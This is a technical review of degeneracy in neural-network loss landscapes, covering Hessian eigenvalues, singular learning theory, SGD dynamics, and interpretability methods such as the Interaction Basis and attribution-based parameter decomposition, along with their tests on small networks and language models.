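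Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proposes an explanation that would favour nearly flat directions. Changing the architecture, the data distribution or the metric on the parameters can lead to a nearby reference configuration whose greater symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero. Returning to the original configuration breaks the symmetry and spreads the eigenvalues out, which would produce the familiar pattern of a large bulk near zero and a few outliers. Whether or not this explanation is right, counting small eigenvalues does not distinguish free directions from higher-order ones.

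### Unused units and Bayesian learning

Unnecessary units are the most concrete reason to expect higher-order directions. For example, a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero sits at a crossing like the one in (ab)², where the lines of minima a = 0 and b = 0 meet.

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, show that inactive and redundant units account for every unusual degeneracy in one class of networks. These networks raise each hidden unit's input to a fixed power r. A unit is inactive if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are a multiple of another unit's in the same layer. If r is large enough, the rank of the output map falls below its maximum exactly when some unit is inactive or redundant. This rank is the number of independent first-order changes that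 small weight changes can make to the network's function.

With two weight layers and at most 10 units in any layer after the input, the theorem requires the activation function to have a power above 810. With three weight layers, the power must be above 72,900. The theorem therefore does not cover any activation function in ordinary use, but it is a reason to look first at unused and duplicated units.

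Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect trained networks to sit at degenerate minima. *Patterning* (2026) notes that the posterior favours the algorithm with the lowest learning coefficient, λ, among those that are equally accurate. Units that do nothing usually lower λ.

But a low λ can also come from free directions. Turning a quadratic direction into a quartic one lowers λ by 1/4, while turning it into a free one lowers λ by 1/2, so Bayesian learning should favour free directions more. In Muta and Imaizumi's network, λ and the multiplicity are the same whether the spare unit only writes or does nothing at all. The posterior is therefore not especially concentrated on the second case, which is the only one where the Hessian undercounts.

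The posterior favours the centre of the crossing (ab)², because both branches have the same λ and the centre has a higher multiplicity. But this preference grows slowly with the amount of data. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the central settings, where both are between −0.1 and 0.1, make up 1% of the possible settings. They make up 18% of the settings with loss below 10⁻⁴, roughly the scale set by 10,000 examples, and 55% of those with loss below 10⁻⁸, the scale set by about 100 million examples.

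### Where the Hessian counts correctly

Giacomo Graziani proved in November 2026 that the Hessian's count is right for almost all functions that a polynomial network can compute. Such a network uses powers as activation functions, so its outputs are polynomials in its inputs. Let k be the maximum rank of the output map. The theorem in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* states that if the rank is k at every parameter setting that computes the target function, then λ = k/2 and the multiplicity is 1. The proof has three steps:

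1. A small change of parameters cannot lower the rank, and k is the maximum, so the rank is constant near each of these settings.
2. By the constant rank theorem of calculus, there are smooth coordinates in which the function depends on the first k parameters and on no others, with different values giving different functions.
3. The loss then lies between two constant multiples of x₁² + … + xₖ². The volume with loss below ε is therefore proportional to ε^(k/2).

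The Hessian has rank k at these settings as well, so they are minimally singular whenever k is smaller than the number of parameters.

Graziani gives a small example of a function that fails the condition. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes b·aʳ·xʳ, where r is at least 2. If the target is c·xʳ, the loss is proportional to

L = (b·aʳ − c)².

If c is not zero, neither is a. The derivative of b·aʳ with respect to b is aʳ, so the rank is 1 everywhere on the solution set and λ = 1/2. If c is zero, the solution set consists of the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. At a = 0 and b = 1, the loss rises as a²ʳ, so a can move by ε^(1/(2r)) and λ = 1/(2r). For r = 3 the possibilities are:

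| Target | a | b | Hessian rank | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

If the loss can rise by 10⁻⁶, a can move by 0.1 at the third setting but only by about 0.0003 at the first. The global λ for the zero function is the smallest local value, 1/6. So a Bayesian learner ends up at a higher-order direction here, because both lines have the same number of free directions.

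The second row shows that the Hessian can be correct even when a unit is unused. With b = 0 and a = 1, the unit contributes nothing, but the Hessian still gives the correct number of constraints, which is one. If the activation were linear, both lines would have λ = 1/2, and the Hessian would fail only where they cross.

Graziani shows that λ does not always fall where the set of functions a network can compute has a singular point. The set can cross itself because two unrelated families of weights produce the same function. If the rank is at its maximum in both families, λ keeps its usual value. In one case with three such families and d = 8 parameters left after removing symmetries, λ is d/2 = 4. When a network has no unused units, only a drop in rank can lower λ.

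How well this supports using the Hessian depends on whether trained networks compute typical functions. Trained networks are not random samples of functions, and a simple task or strong weight decay may lead to one of the exceptions. Functions close to an exception can also matter, because a target of 0.001·xʳ is hard to distinguish from zero at the loss scales people usually care about.

Other models for which λ is known are often well behaved. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives λ for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Each hidden unit with d incoming and p outgoing weights adds (d + p − 1)/2 to λ, until λ reaches half the number of quantities that determine the network's function. The 1 is subtracted because a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled together without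 changing that function. For addition modulo 7, d is 14 and p is 7, so ten units give λ = 100. The formula holds for typical weights. If some units are duplicates or do nothing, it applies to the remaining units, but only where the solution set is smooth.

The toy model of superposition is an older example with a more direct link to interpretability. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a network with 12 weights and 6 biases is trained to compress six features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. Good solutions represent the features as the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon leaves one out.

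Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so there are 17 constraints on the 18 parameters and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the missing feature's two weights and its bias are also free, so there are 14 constraints and λ = 7. These counts match the theoretical values exactly because both solutions are minimally singular. Some solutions with four corners lie at kinks in the loss, where the usual theory does not apply. λ helped to explain which polygons the posterior favoured at different sample sizes, even though the pentagon and the hexagon have no higher-order directions.

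### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD computes each step from a random batch of examples. *Math for AI safety* cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, but notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* understood why SGD would find broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several basins intersect.

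*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes how adding noise of equal strength in every direction can drive gradient descent to a point where lines of minima cross. Suppose the loss is (ab)², which is minimal on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and the parameters start on the line b = 0. Noise keeps pushing b away from zero, and whenever b is nonzero, the loss also slopes in a, which pulls a towards zero. Averaged over the fast motion of b, this pull is proportional to 1/a, so it grows without limit as a approaches zero. In the limit of small steps, the parameters should reach the crossing point and stay there.

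The loss (b·aʳ)² gives a similar result. The parameters start on the line b = 0, where the Hessian's rank correctly counts the effective parameters, and drift to the line a = 0, where λ is lower and the Hessian is zero. They then keep moving along that line. Larsson derives the motion expected in the limit but does not prove that the process converges to it. The results also require an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

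The noise in ordinary SGD varies with direction. For squared error with noisy labels, the random part of the gradient is the label noise times the derivative of the output. If a network computes a·b·x and should output zero, the derivative with respect to a on the arm a = 0 is b·x, so noise moves a and the parameters drift towards the centre much as before. If the network computes a²·b·x instead, both derivatives vanish at a = 0, so the noise vanishes too and the parameters stay where they are.

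*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024) found that, in simulations with two parameters, if the loss was quadratic across a line of minima, SGD travelled along the line to the most degenerate point. If the loss was higher-order across the line, SGD stayed near where it arrived, while the Bayesian posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point. In simulations with one parameter, SGD with a large enough learning rate escaped from a quadratic minimum to a degenerate one, but never from a degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one.

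So SGD can fail to reach the solution with the lowest λ. The Hessian is still not enough to describe the loss where SGD got stuck, because higher-order terms matter there too. However, the models were very simple, linear in the input with at most two parameters. According to the post, large language models also usually stop training before they converge.

Noise can also move parameters along free directions, but this has no bearing on whether higher-order terms matter. Wu (2024) proves that, for a broad class of symmetries, gradient noise steadily moves the parameters along the symmetry to the same balanced point wherever they start. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) is more relevant because it argues that gradient noise attracts SGD towards simpler subnetworks.

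Comparisons between SGD and the posterior in real networks are harder to interpret. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles into a modified posterior that accounts for how easily it can reach each region. They trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and the solutions clustered at low estimates of λ. SGD concentrated on a different group of solutions from the posterior, but their correction made the two distributions almost identical. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with SGD's results. The theory also assumes that SGD reaches a steady state and does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

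In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues found that the estimated λ rose in steps during SGD training, each time the loss fell. At least in that model, training moved towards less degenerate solutions whenever they were more accurate.

### Measuring the order of a direction

Shirodkar's two 2026 papers on "dead directions" look directly for higher-order directions in trained networks. They use the rule that if the loss rises as t²ᵏ along a direction, the Fisher matrix's value along it grows as t²ᵏ⁻². The simplest case is a normal distribution with mean θᵏ and variance 1, where the true mean is zero. The divergence is then θ²ᵏ/2 and the Fisher value is k²θ²ᵏ⁻². For k = 2, these are θ⁴/2 and 4θ².

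Shirodkar's theorem assumes that the Fisher matrix is positive in every direction except the chosen one. It also assumes that the other directions cannot reproduce, to first order, the leading effect of moving along the chosen direction, and that the higher-order terms are well behaved. A network with symmetries fails the first condition unless one sets the symmetry directions aside. Measurements made during training can also produce a clean power law with the wrong exponent, because the prediction errors shrink at the same time.

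*Measuring Dead Directions* therefore works with a finished network:

1. Find a candidate direction with K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Fisher matrix by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Directions in which these matrices nearly vanish are candidates.
2. Move the parameters a distance t along the candidate and calculate the Fisher value at many values of t.
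3. Plot both on logarithmic scales. If the slope is s, the order k is 1 + s/2.
4. Check the size of the Fisher value, because a curved symmetry direction can have the same slope as a quartic direction but is far flatter.

For an unused unit, the activation function determines the answer in advance. If the incoming and outgoing weights all grow in proportion to t, a ReLU unit's contribution grows as t², so k is 2 and the loss grows as t⁴. A squared-ReLU unit's contribution grows as t³, so k is 3. GELU is approximately linear near zero and behaves like ReLU. The measurements agree with these predictions:

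| Trained network | Task | Predicted k | Measured k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared ReLU | modular addition | 3 | 3 |
| Transformer, GELU | modular addition | 2 | 2 |
| Vision transformer, squared ReLU | 100 ImageNet classes | 3 | 3.00 |
| Vision transformer, GELU | 100 ImageNet classes | 2 | 2.02–2.03 |
| Linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers | low-rank target | 3, 4, 5 | 3.00, 4.02, 5.07 |

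The predicted orders also appeared in convolutional networks whose spare channels had died under weight decay. So training can produce higher-order directions even in networks with more than a handful of weights. In the vision transformers, the unused part of the measured layer had between 2 and 100 dimensions, out of 1,024 hidden units.

These networks had favourable conditions, however, because they had more units than they needed and weight decay could remove the spare ones. The one large pretrained model in the study, a DINOv2 vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, had no unused units in any of its twelve blocks. In each block, the smallest unit's combined weight size was at least 44% of the median. The flat directions the method found came from symmetries, so moving along them changed the loss very little or not at all.

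The optimiser also affects whether a trained network sits where higher-order terms matter. In a deep transformer trained with the standard version of the Muon optimiser, no direction had a clear order. In a small network with a squared-ReLU layer, the widely used AdamW optimiser left clean unused units when the labels were exact. With even the smallest amount of label noise tested, the spare units began to fit the noise and none ended up unused. SGD and Adam still produced unused units at every noise level. Real data are noisy, so large networks trained with AdamW may have fewer unused units than these experiments suggest.

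### Whether an interpreter needs these directions

An unused unit has no role in the network's computation, so someone interpreting the network can delete it. Its higher-order directions describe what would happen if the network started to use it, which is relevant to training but not to explaining the current network.

A similar case arises when two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights. Shifting outgoing weight from one unit to the other leaves the network's output unchanged. Moving their incoming weights apart by equal and opposite amounts t changes the output only in proportion to t², because the first-order effects cancel, so the loss rises as t⁴. The Hessian doesn't capture this rise, but the two units would count as one in an accurate explanation anyway.

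In the networks that Kohn and colleagues study, removing unused units and merging duplicated ones gives a smaller network that computes the same function and has the maximum rank for its size. Graziani's argument applies to the smaller network, so the Hessian counts its constraints correctly and the problem with higher-order terms disappears, at least for those networks. The Hessian's eigenvectors would still depend on the choice of coordinates, so they may not match the network's features.

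Higher-order terms would be a more serious problem in components that the network uses, because an interpreter would need to know about them. Examples are the two components that back each other up in a + b − ab, and an attention layer that has fixed firmly on one word. But the higher-order directions that *Measuring Dead Directions* identified in trained networks came from unused units and channels, or from unused directions in linear networks. It also looked for attention heads that had died entirely and found no clean example. Ji and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-1B are closer to what an interpreter needs, because they compare the quadratic approximation with the actual loss in a working language model.

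## Using degeneracy to choose a basis for activations

Free directions leave part of a trained network's weights arbitrary, as with the value and output matrices of an attention head. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a description of the network that stays the same when the parameters move along free directions. They identify three sources of free directions in fully connected networks, but do not expect the list to be complete. They use the first two to choose new axes for each layer's activations.

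### Three sources of freedom

Let f be the activations of one layer and W the weight matrix that leads to the next layer, whose units receive the inputs p = Wf. For an output F of the network, the derivative with respect to a single weight is

∂F/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂F/∂pᵢ) · fⱼ.

The first factor is the gradient passed back to receiving unit i, and the second is the activation of sending unit j. By the Gram-matrix identity, the Hessian of the behavioural loss depends only on these products, so a linear dependence among the activations or among the gradients gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues.

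In a small example, four ReLU units feed three units in the next layer through 12 weights. Units 1 and 2 fire (have activations above zero) on exactly the same inputs. Unit 3 fires on some of these inputs and unit 4 on the rest. The activations always satisfy f₁ = f₃ + f₄, so they span only three of the four possible dimensions.

This dependence is the first source of freedom. Raising the weight from unit 1 to a receiving unit by t, and lowering the weights from units 3 and 4 by t each, changes that unit's input by t(f₁ − f₃ − f₄), which is always zero. This works for each of the three receiving units, so the dependence gives three free directions.

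The second source is dependence among the gradients. If the network's outputs do not change to first order with p₃, all four weights into the third receiving unit have zero curvature, but changing them may still raise the loss. Suppose that this unit squares its input, which is currently zero on every example. Changing one of its weights by t then changes the output in proportion to t², and the loss rises as t⁴. Together, the two dependencies account for six zero eigenvalues rather than seven, because one direction belongs to both groups.

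The third source is ReLUs that fire together. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. Units 1 and 2 always have the same multiplier, so one can mix their inputs with a 2 × 2 matrix C and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights with C⁻¹. This works if C has no negative entries, or if the change is too small to switch any unit on or off. The four entries of C give four directions. Units 3 and 4 each have a different firing pattern, so one can only rescale them, which adds one direction each, for a total of 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Four of these are the rescalings found in every ReLU network, one per unit, so the shared firing pattern adds two.

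The general rules are:

| Source | Directions | In the example | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dependence among activations | one per receiving unit | 3 | yes, at any distance |
| One dependence among gradients | one per sending unit | 4 | only if no higher-order terms interfere |
| ReLUs that fire together | sum of the squared block sizes | 6 | yes, until a unit switches on or off |

The first and third sources together give nine free directions here, but their counts do not always simply add. If the dependence were f₁ = 2f₂ instead, the total would be seven, because any change made by mixing the two proportional units could also be made by rescaling them and using the first freedom.

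Attention heads can also have the third kind of freedom. If two heads in the same layer always attend to the same words, part of what one reads can be shifted to the other, in either direction. For heads of size 128, this adds 2 × 128² = 32,768 free directions to the 16,384 that each head already has.

In real networks the dependencies are only approximate. At a loss scale of ε, Bushnaq and colleagues ignore an activation direction if its typical size is below √ε, since the weights that read from it can then change by about 1 before the loss rises by ε. A dependence may also fail on inputs outside the dataset. They argue that weight decay limits this problem because it pushes towards zero any weights that have no effect during training. The missing direction would then not affect the network's output even if new inputs contained it.

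### From free weights to missing interactions

A description with fewer connections should be easier to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues show that freedoms of the first and third kinds make it possible to remove at least one connection for every free direction except the rescalings.

In the example, f₄ always equals f₁ − f₃, so we can replace unit 4's outgoing weights by changing those of units 1 and 3. We add each of unit 4's weights to the corresponding weight of unit 1, subtract it from that of unit 3, and then set it to zero. The next layer receives the same inputs through three fewer connections.

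We can remove two more interactions by changing how we describe the pair that fires together. Suppose their inputs are p₁ = 2g₁ + g₂ and p₂ = g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are earlier activations. Since the pair has a common multiplier, f₁ − f₂ is that multiplier times g₁, and 2f₂ − f₁ is the multiplier times g₂. Describing the pair by these two combinations removes two of the four interactions.

This second step is less complete than the first. The earlier activations still jointly determine whether the pair fires, but the description ignores this by treating the firing pattern as fixed. The new variables can also be negative, so no ReLUs could output them. They describe the network but don't give an alternative set of weights for it.

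The argument does not show that the remaining variables would make sense to a person. It is also awkward to apply when the dependencies are approximate, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose a more practical construction, the Interaction Basis.

### The Interaction Basis

The construction starts from K-FAC. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced this approximation to the Fisher matrix to speed up training. For two weights in the same layer, the exact curvature is the average, over the data, of a product of two activations times a product of two gradients. K-FAC replaces the average of the whole with the product of two averages:

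H₍ᵢⱼ₎,₍ᵢ′ⱼ′₎ ≈ Aⱼⱼ′ · Sᵢᵢ′.

The activation matrix A is the average of ffᵀ, and the gradient matrix S is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to p. *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks using Kronecker Product* (2022) states the two assumptions involved: weights in different layers have no joint curvature, and activations are independent of gradients. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) states a weaker version of the second assumption, that products of activations are independent of products of gradients.

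A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while A and S have only a million each. Each eigenvector of the approximate block pairs an eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. A zero eigenvalue therefore comes from a linear dependence among the activations or among the gradients.

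To turn this into a basis for the activations, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the gradients back one step further, from p to f. The corresponding matrix is M = WᵀSW, which is also zero along any direction that W ignores. They then look for coordinates in which A and M are both diagonal:

1. Calculate A and M from the activations and gradients on the dataset.
2. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of A and discard directions whose eigenvalue is zero.
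3. Divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. All coordinates now have the same average square and are uncorrelated, so any further rotation preserves this property.
4. Express M in the new coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors.
5. Discard directions in which M is zero, and rescale the others according to their eigenvalues.

In the last step, the paper's main text divides by the square roots of M's eigenvalues, while its appendix multiplies by them. Multiplying seems to be intended, because it gives larger values to features that affect the output more.

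The Interaction Basis can rank two uncorrelated activations differently from PCA. Suppose the first has an average square of 100, but raising it by 1 changes the output by only 0.01. The second has an average square of 1, and raising it by 1 changes the output by 1. PCA ranks the first activation higher, but the Interaction Basis ranks the second higher because their eigenvalues are 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and 1 × 1² = 1.

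The method also solves the rescaling problem that affects Hessian eigenvectors. Applying any invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations and compensating in the weights leaves the Interaction Basis unchanged, except that axes may flip. If several eigenvalues of M are equal, the corresponding axes may also rotate among themselves.

For the toy-price model, 2 × red + 3 × round, the method finds a single feature, the price. The two properties span two dimensions, but the output depends on only one combination of them. Multiplying the signal for red by ten and dividing its weight by ten would not change this feature. However, the method does not recover red and round as separate features, which a person would probably use to explain the model.

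Bushnaq and colleagues prove a similar result for deep linear networks, where a variant of the method gives every layer the same features, the principal components of the final output, and connects each feature only to its counterpart in the next layer. This is the simplest description of a linear network, since its matrices multiply out to a single matrix. It is less clear what the basis achieves when the layers are nonlinear.

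### What the two matrices leave out

Shirodkar points out that the matrices being diagonalised are the K-FAC factors, and that the third source of freedom, ReLUs that fire together, remains. This freedom involves compensating changes in two layers, so K-FAC misses it. For the loss (1 − ab)² at a = b = 1, every entry of the Hessian is 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. If a and b belong to different layers, K-FAC sets the off-diagonal entries to zero, so both eigenvalues become 2 and the approximation no longer shows the free direction.

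The proof about missing interactions covers the first and third sources of degeneracy, but the Interaction Basis removes the first and second. The proof therefore supports only the part of the method that removes the first source.

Averaging activations and gradients separately can hide further degenerate directions. Consider a layer with two sending and two receiving units. On half of the inputs, only the first sending unit is active and only the first receiving unit affects the output. On the other half, the same is true of the second units. The two weights that connect a first unit to a second unit never affect the output, so the Hessian has rank 2. But A and S each have ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so K-FAC gives all four weights the same curvature of ¼. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that both independence assumptions are strong, and suggest that avoiding them might require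 a basis with more directions than the layer has dimensions.

Singular learning theory motivates the Interaction Basis, but the algorithm ignores higher-order terms. It uses only first derivatives of the outputs, which determine the curvature of the behavioural loss. In this respect it is closer to the earlier proposal to read features from the Hessian than to the learning coefficient. It discards any direction with zero gradient, whether the loss is constant along that direction or changes only at higher order.

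That is reasonable for an unused unit, but it can be wrong for a feature the network uses. Suppose an activation f is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and the network's output is tanh(10f). The activation completely determines the output, but the derivative is below 10⁻⁷ at both values, so any practical threshold would probably discard it. An attention layer that puts nearly all its weight on one word has the same problem. Adding the next few derivatives might not help much, because the output changes only when f changes by a large amount.

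### Why degeneracy might favour modules

Bushnaq and colleagues also use degeneracy to argue that trained networks may consist of modules, groups of units that interact more with one another than with the rest of the network. If two modules have separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them, the behavioural loss is a sum of two terms with no shared parameters. Moving along a free direction in one module then has no effect on the free directions in the other, so the total number of free directions is the sum of the numbers in each module.

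Connections between modules can reduce this freedom. If the first module passes a variable to the second, a change that preserves the first module's output may still alter that variable. To be sure that free directions in the two modules do not interfere, we must count only those that preserve every variable passed between them. Each variable adds a constraint, which tends to raise the learning coefficient. If training favours low learning coefficients, it should favour modules with few connections, other things being equal.

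The strength of a connection matters as well. Suppose that a variable affects the second module through a weight w. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that, at loss scale ε, the number of freedoms it removes is

γ = γ₀ · (1 − 2 log w / log ε),

where γ₀ is the number that a connection of strength 1 would remove, and w lies between √ε and 1. Weaker connections remove none. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.1 removes two thirds of γ₀, and a weight of 0.01 removes one third. One connection of strength 0.1 therefore costs as much as two of strength 0.01, although its weight is five times their sum.

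This suggests searching for modules by dividing the network into groups that minimize the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between them, with each strength measured relative to the cutoff. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would reduce degeneracy by the same amount at full strength.

A larger gap in the argument is that it holds the weights between modules fixed. Changing those weights may create other free directions, but nobody has shown how many. The most degenerate solution to a real task might not be modular, or the task might have no accurate modular solution. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but know of no general reason why non-modular networks should have more free directions.

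### Tests on small networks

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a variant of the method that takes less compute. The original version measures how each layer affects the network's final output. The local version measures how each layer affects the features of the next layer, working backwards from the last layer. In a network trained on modular addition, the two versions needed almost the same number of connections to preserve accuracy: 131 and 133 across the attention layer, and 82 each across the feedforward layer.

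The researchers represented each network as a graph, with features as nodes and interactions as edges. They measured the interactions with integrated gradients, which combine gradients along a path from zero to the actual activations. They then removed as many edges as possible, weakest first, while keeping performance close to the original. For comparison, they also used PCA.

The first test used five transformers trained from different random starting points to add numbers modulo 113. The local basis was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant features. In the layer between attention and the feedforward units, about 14 PCA features across the five networks seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 in the local basis. The researchers identified these features by inspecting the graphs, so the counts are approximate.

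However, the features were no easier to interpret. Networks of this kind use waves of several frequencies, and a clean feature should contain mainly one. Among the leading features of four of the networks, 61 met this standard in the local basis and 63 in PCA. In the fifth, 13 did in the local basis and 5 in PCA. The local basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feedforward layer in only three. The search for modules roughly separated the frequencies in one network. The researchers had chosen this network as the simplest and adjusted the search for it. The search worked less well on the other networks.

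The results were clearer for five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each had two hidden layers of 60 ReLU units and was about 47% accurate. The local basis needed fewer connections than PCA at every layer in every network. In the network examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of neighbouring layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value.

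One direction in each layer also separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. In the final layer, this direction ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other with probability 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the full network.

The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along the direction, so the direction might have had another function. To check, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the replacement gives the network part of the answer. But the improvement would probably have been smaller, or accuracy might have fallen, if the rest of the variation had been important for telling the ten classes apart.

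### The result on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied the local basis to two language models, GPT2-small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (one million). In GPT2-small, a word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the first four directions. PCA found similar directions. Most of the other features had no clear meaning. For example, one responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to some surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its intermediate values.

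In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small while increasing the loss by less than 0.1. The local basis did slightly better in some early attention layers and most feedforward layers, but the results were noisy. The researchers described 0.1 as a large increase, useful for comparing the methods but not as evidence that the removed interactions were unimportant.

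The basis had a more consistent advantage over PCA on TinyStories-1M, possibly because the model was smaller or because the researchers were able to calculate the basis from more data. They did not repeat the GPT2-small test with more data, since even raising the share of removable interactions from 80% to 90% would not have made the model understandable. They found no evidence of modules in either language model. *The Local Interaction Basis*, a post by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind both papers, called the outcome "mostly a negative result".

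The researchers' main explanation is superposition. Like the Hessian's eigenvectors within a layer, the features in this basis cannot outnumber the layer's dimensions. They had deliberately accepted this limit, partly because it was the simplest place to start and partly because many others were already working on superposition.

This explanation fits the contrast between the small networks and the language models, but the tests did not isolate superposition as the cause. The K-FAC assumptions might also have failed. The results also do not show whether higher-order information would have helped, since the method used none.

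A commenter on Apollo Research's post noticed a possible tension between superposition and degeneracy. A network could use fewer directions in parameter space than it has weights, while representing more features than it has activation dimensions. The commenter saw no contradiction, but thought this would require a special and possibly fragile relationship with the data.

The initial hope was to extend the Interaction Basis to allow for superposition. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* later questioned whether activations were the right place to look for features, because methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation may find patterns in the activations rather than the features the network uses in its computations. The Interaction Basis avoids part of this problem by using gradients, but it still describes each layer with a fixed set of axes.

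Several of the same researchers then turned to dividing up the parameters, using a method that Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach required, and by 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues had applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters. Braun and colleagues describe research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration, but they look for directions that have no effect on some inputs, even if they matter on others. Such directions cannot be identified from averages over the whole dataset, such as A and M.

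## Splitting parameters by the inputs on which they matter

Parameters that are constrained on average over a dataset can still be free to vary on individual inputs. The toy-price model predicts θ₁ × red + θ₂ × round. For a dataset of a red ball, a red brick and a green ball, its Hessian has full rank, so neither weight is free. But θ₂ is multiplied by zero on the red brick, so its value doesn't affect the predicted price there, and the same is true of θ₁ on the green ball. Each weight matters on some inputs but not on others, which makes it a candidate for a separate mechanism.

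Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a method in January 2025. They note that the learning coefficient measures degeneracy over all the data, and that a later refinement measures it over a subset someone must choose in advance. They wanted to find the subsets and the directions together. Splitting the data can only add free directions, since a direction that is free on the whole dataset is also free on every part.

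Degeneracy on a single input is too common to identify a mechanism by itself. If a network has N parameters and one output, its behavioural loss on one input has a Hessian of rank at most 1, so at least N − 1 independent directions have zero curvature. Researchers therefore look for a single set of parts for the whole dataset, with only a few used on each input.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

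Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of Braun and colleagues, writes the trained parameters as a sum of components:

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component is a vector with one entry for every parameter. For the toy prices, (2, 3) could be (2, 0) + (0, 3). The network itself stays fixed while training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and θ*.
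2. The minimality loss compares outputs. For each input, APD picks the few components that appear to matter most, runs the network with only their sum as its parameters, and measures how far the output moves.
3. The simplicity loss penalises components that have a high rank or spread over many layers. It uses powers of the singular values, because gradient descent cannot minimise a rank directly.

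Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could count as a single component, which would be enough to reproduce its output on every input. Together, the losses approximately minimize the number of bits needed to describe what the network does on each input. With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. Suppose that recording its effect takes another 8 bits per unit of rank. Two rank-one parts then take 36 bits on an input that uses both and 18 on an input that uses one, while a merged component takes 26 either way. Merging them shortens the description on average if both are used on more than four ninths of the inputs that use either.

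Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, which represents five features in two hidden dimensions. Its encoding matrix has five columns, one per feature, and an input with a single feature uses only one of them. APD recovered the columns' directions almost exactly (cosine similarity 0.998), but its columns were about 11% too short. A singular value decomposition of the same 2 × 5 matrix could give at most two parts.

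Another network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were split between two layers, though some components partly covered a second function. Removing half of the components hardly changed the output as long as the components for the active inputs remained, but changed it a lot otherwise.

### Why the attributions were fragile

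To decide which components matter on an input x, APD uses derivatives. If the network has d outputs f₁, …, f_d, the attribution A_c of component P_c satisfies

A_c(x)² = (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x, θ*) · P_c)².

Apart from the factor 1/d, this is the quadratic approximation to the behavioural loss on x after removing P_c. So APD still uses curvature, but only to choose components and only for one input at a time.

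The approximation fails when components can substitute for each other, as in the network a + b − ab. At a = b = 1, both attributions are zero, although removing both weights changes the output from 1 to 0. Braun and colleagues give a more realistic example, an attention head that puts almost all its attention on one word.

APD runs the network with the components it has chosen, so such a mistake would show up in the minimality loss, but training would then adjust the wrong components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the June 2025 paper on APD's successor, warns that consistent errors of this kind can push the whole decomposition in the wrong direction.

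APD also tries only one combination of components per input, which allows a decomposition unrelated to the network. For example, the components could be separate expert networks, one for each task, plus a last component equal to θ* minus their sum. These components add up to θ*, and one expert is enough for any input. Braun and colleagues' definition excludes this case by requiring that unused components can be removed partially and in any combination, but they relied on the attributions to check this approximately.

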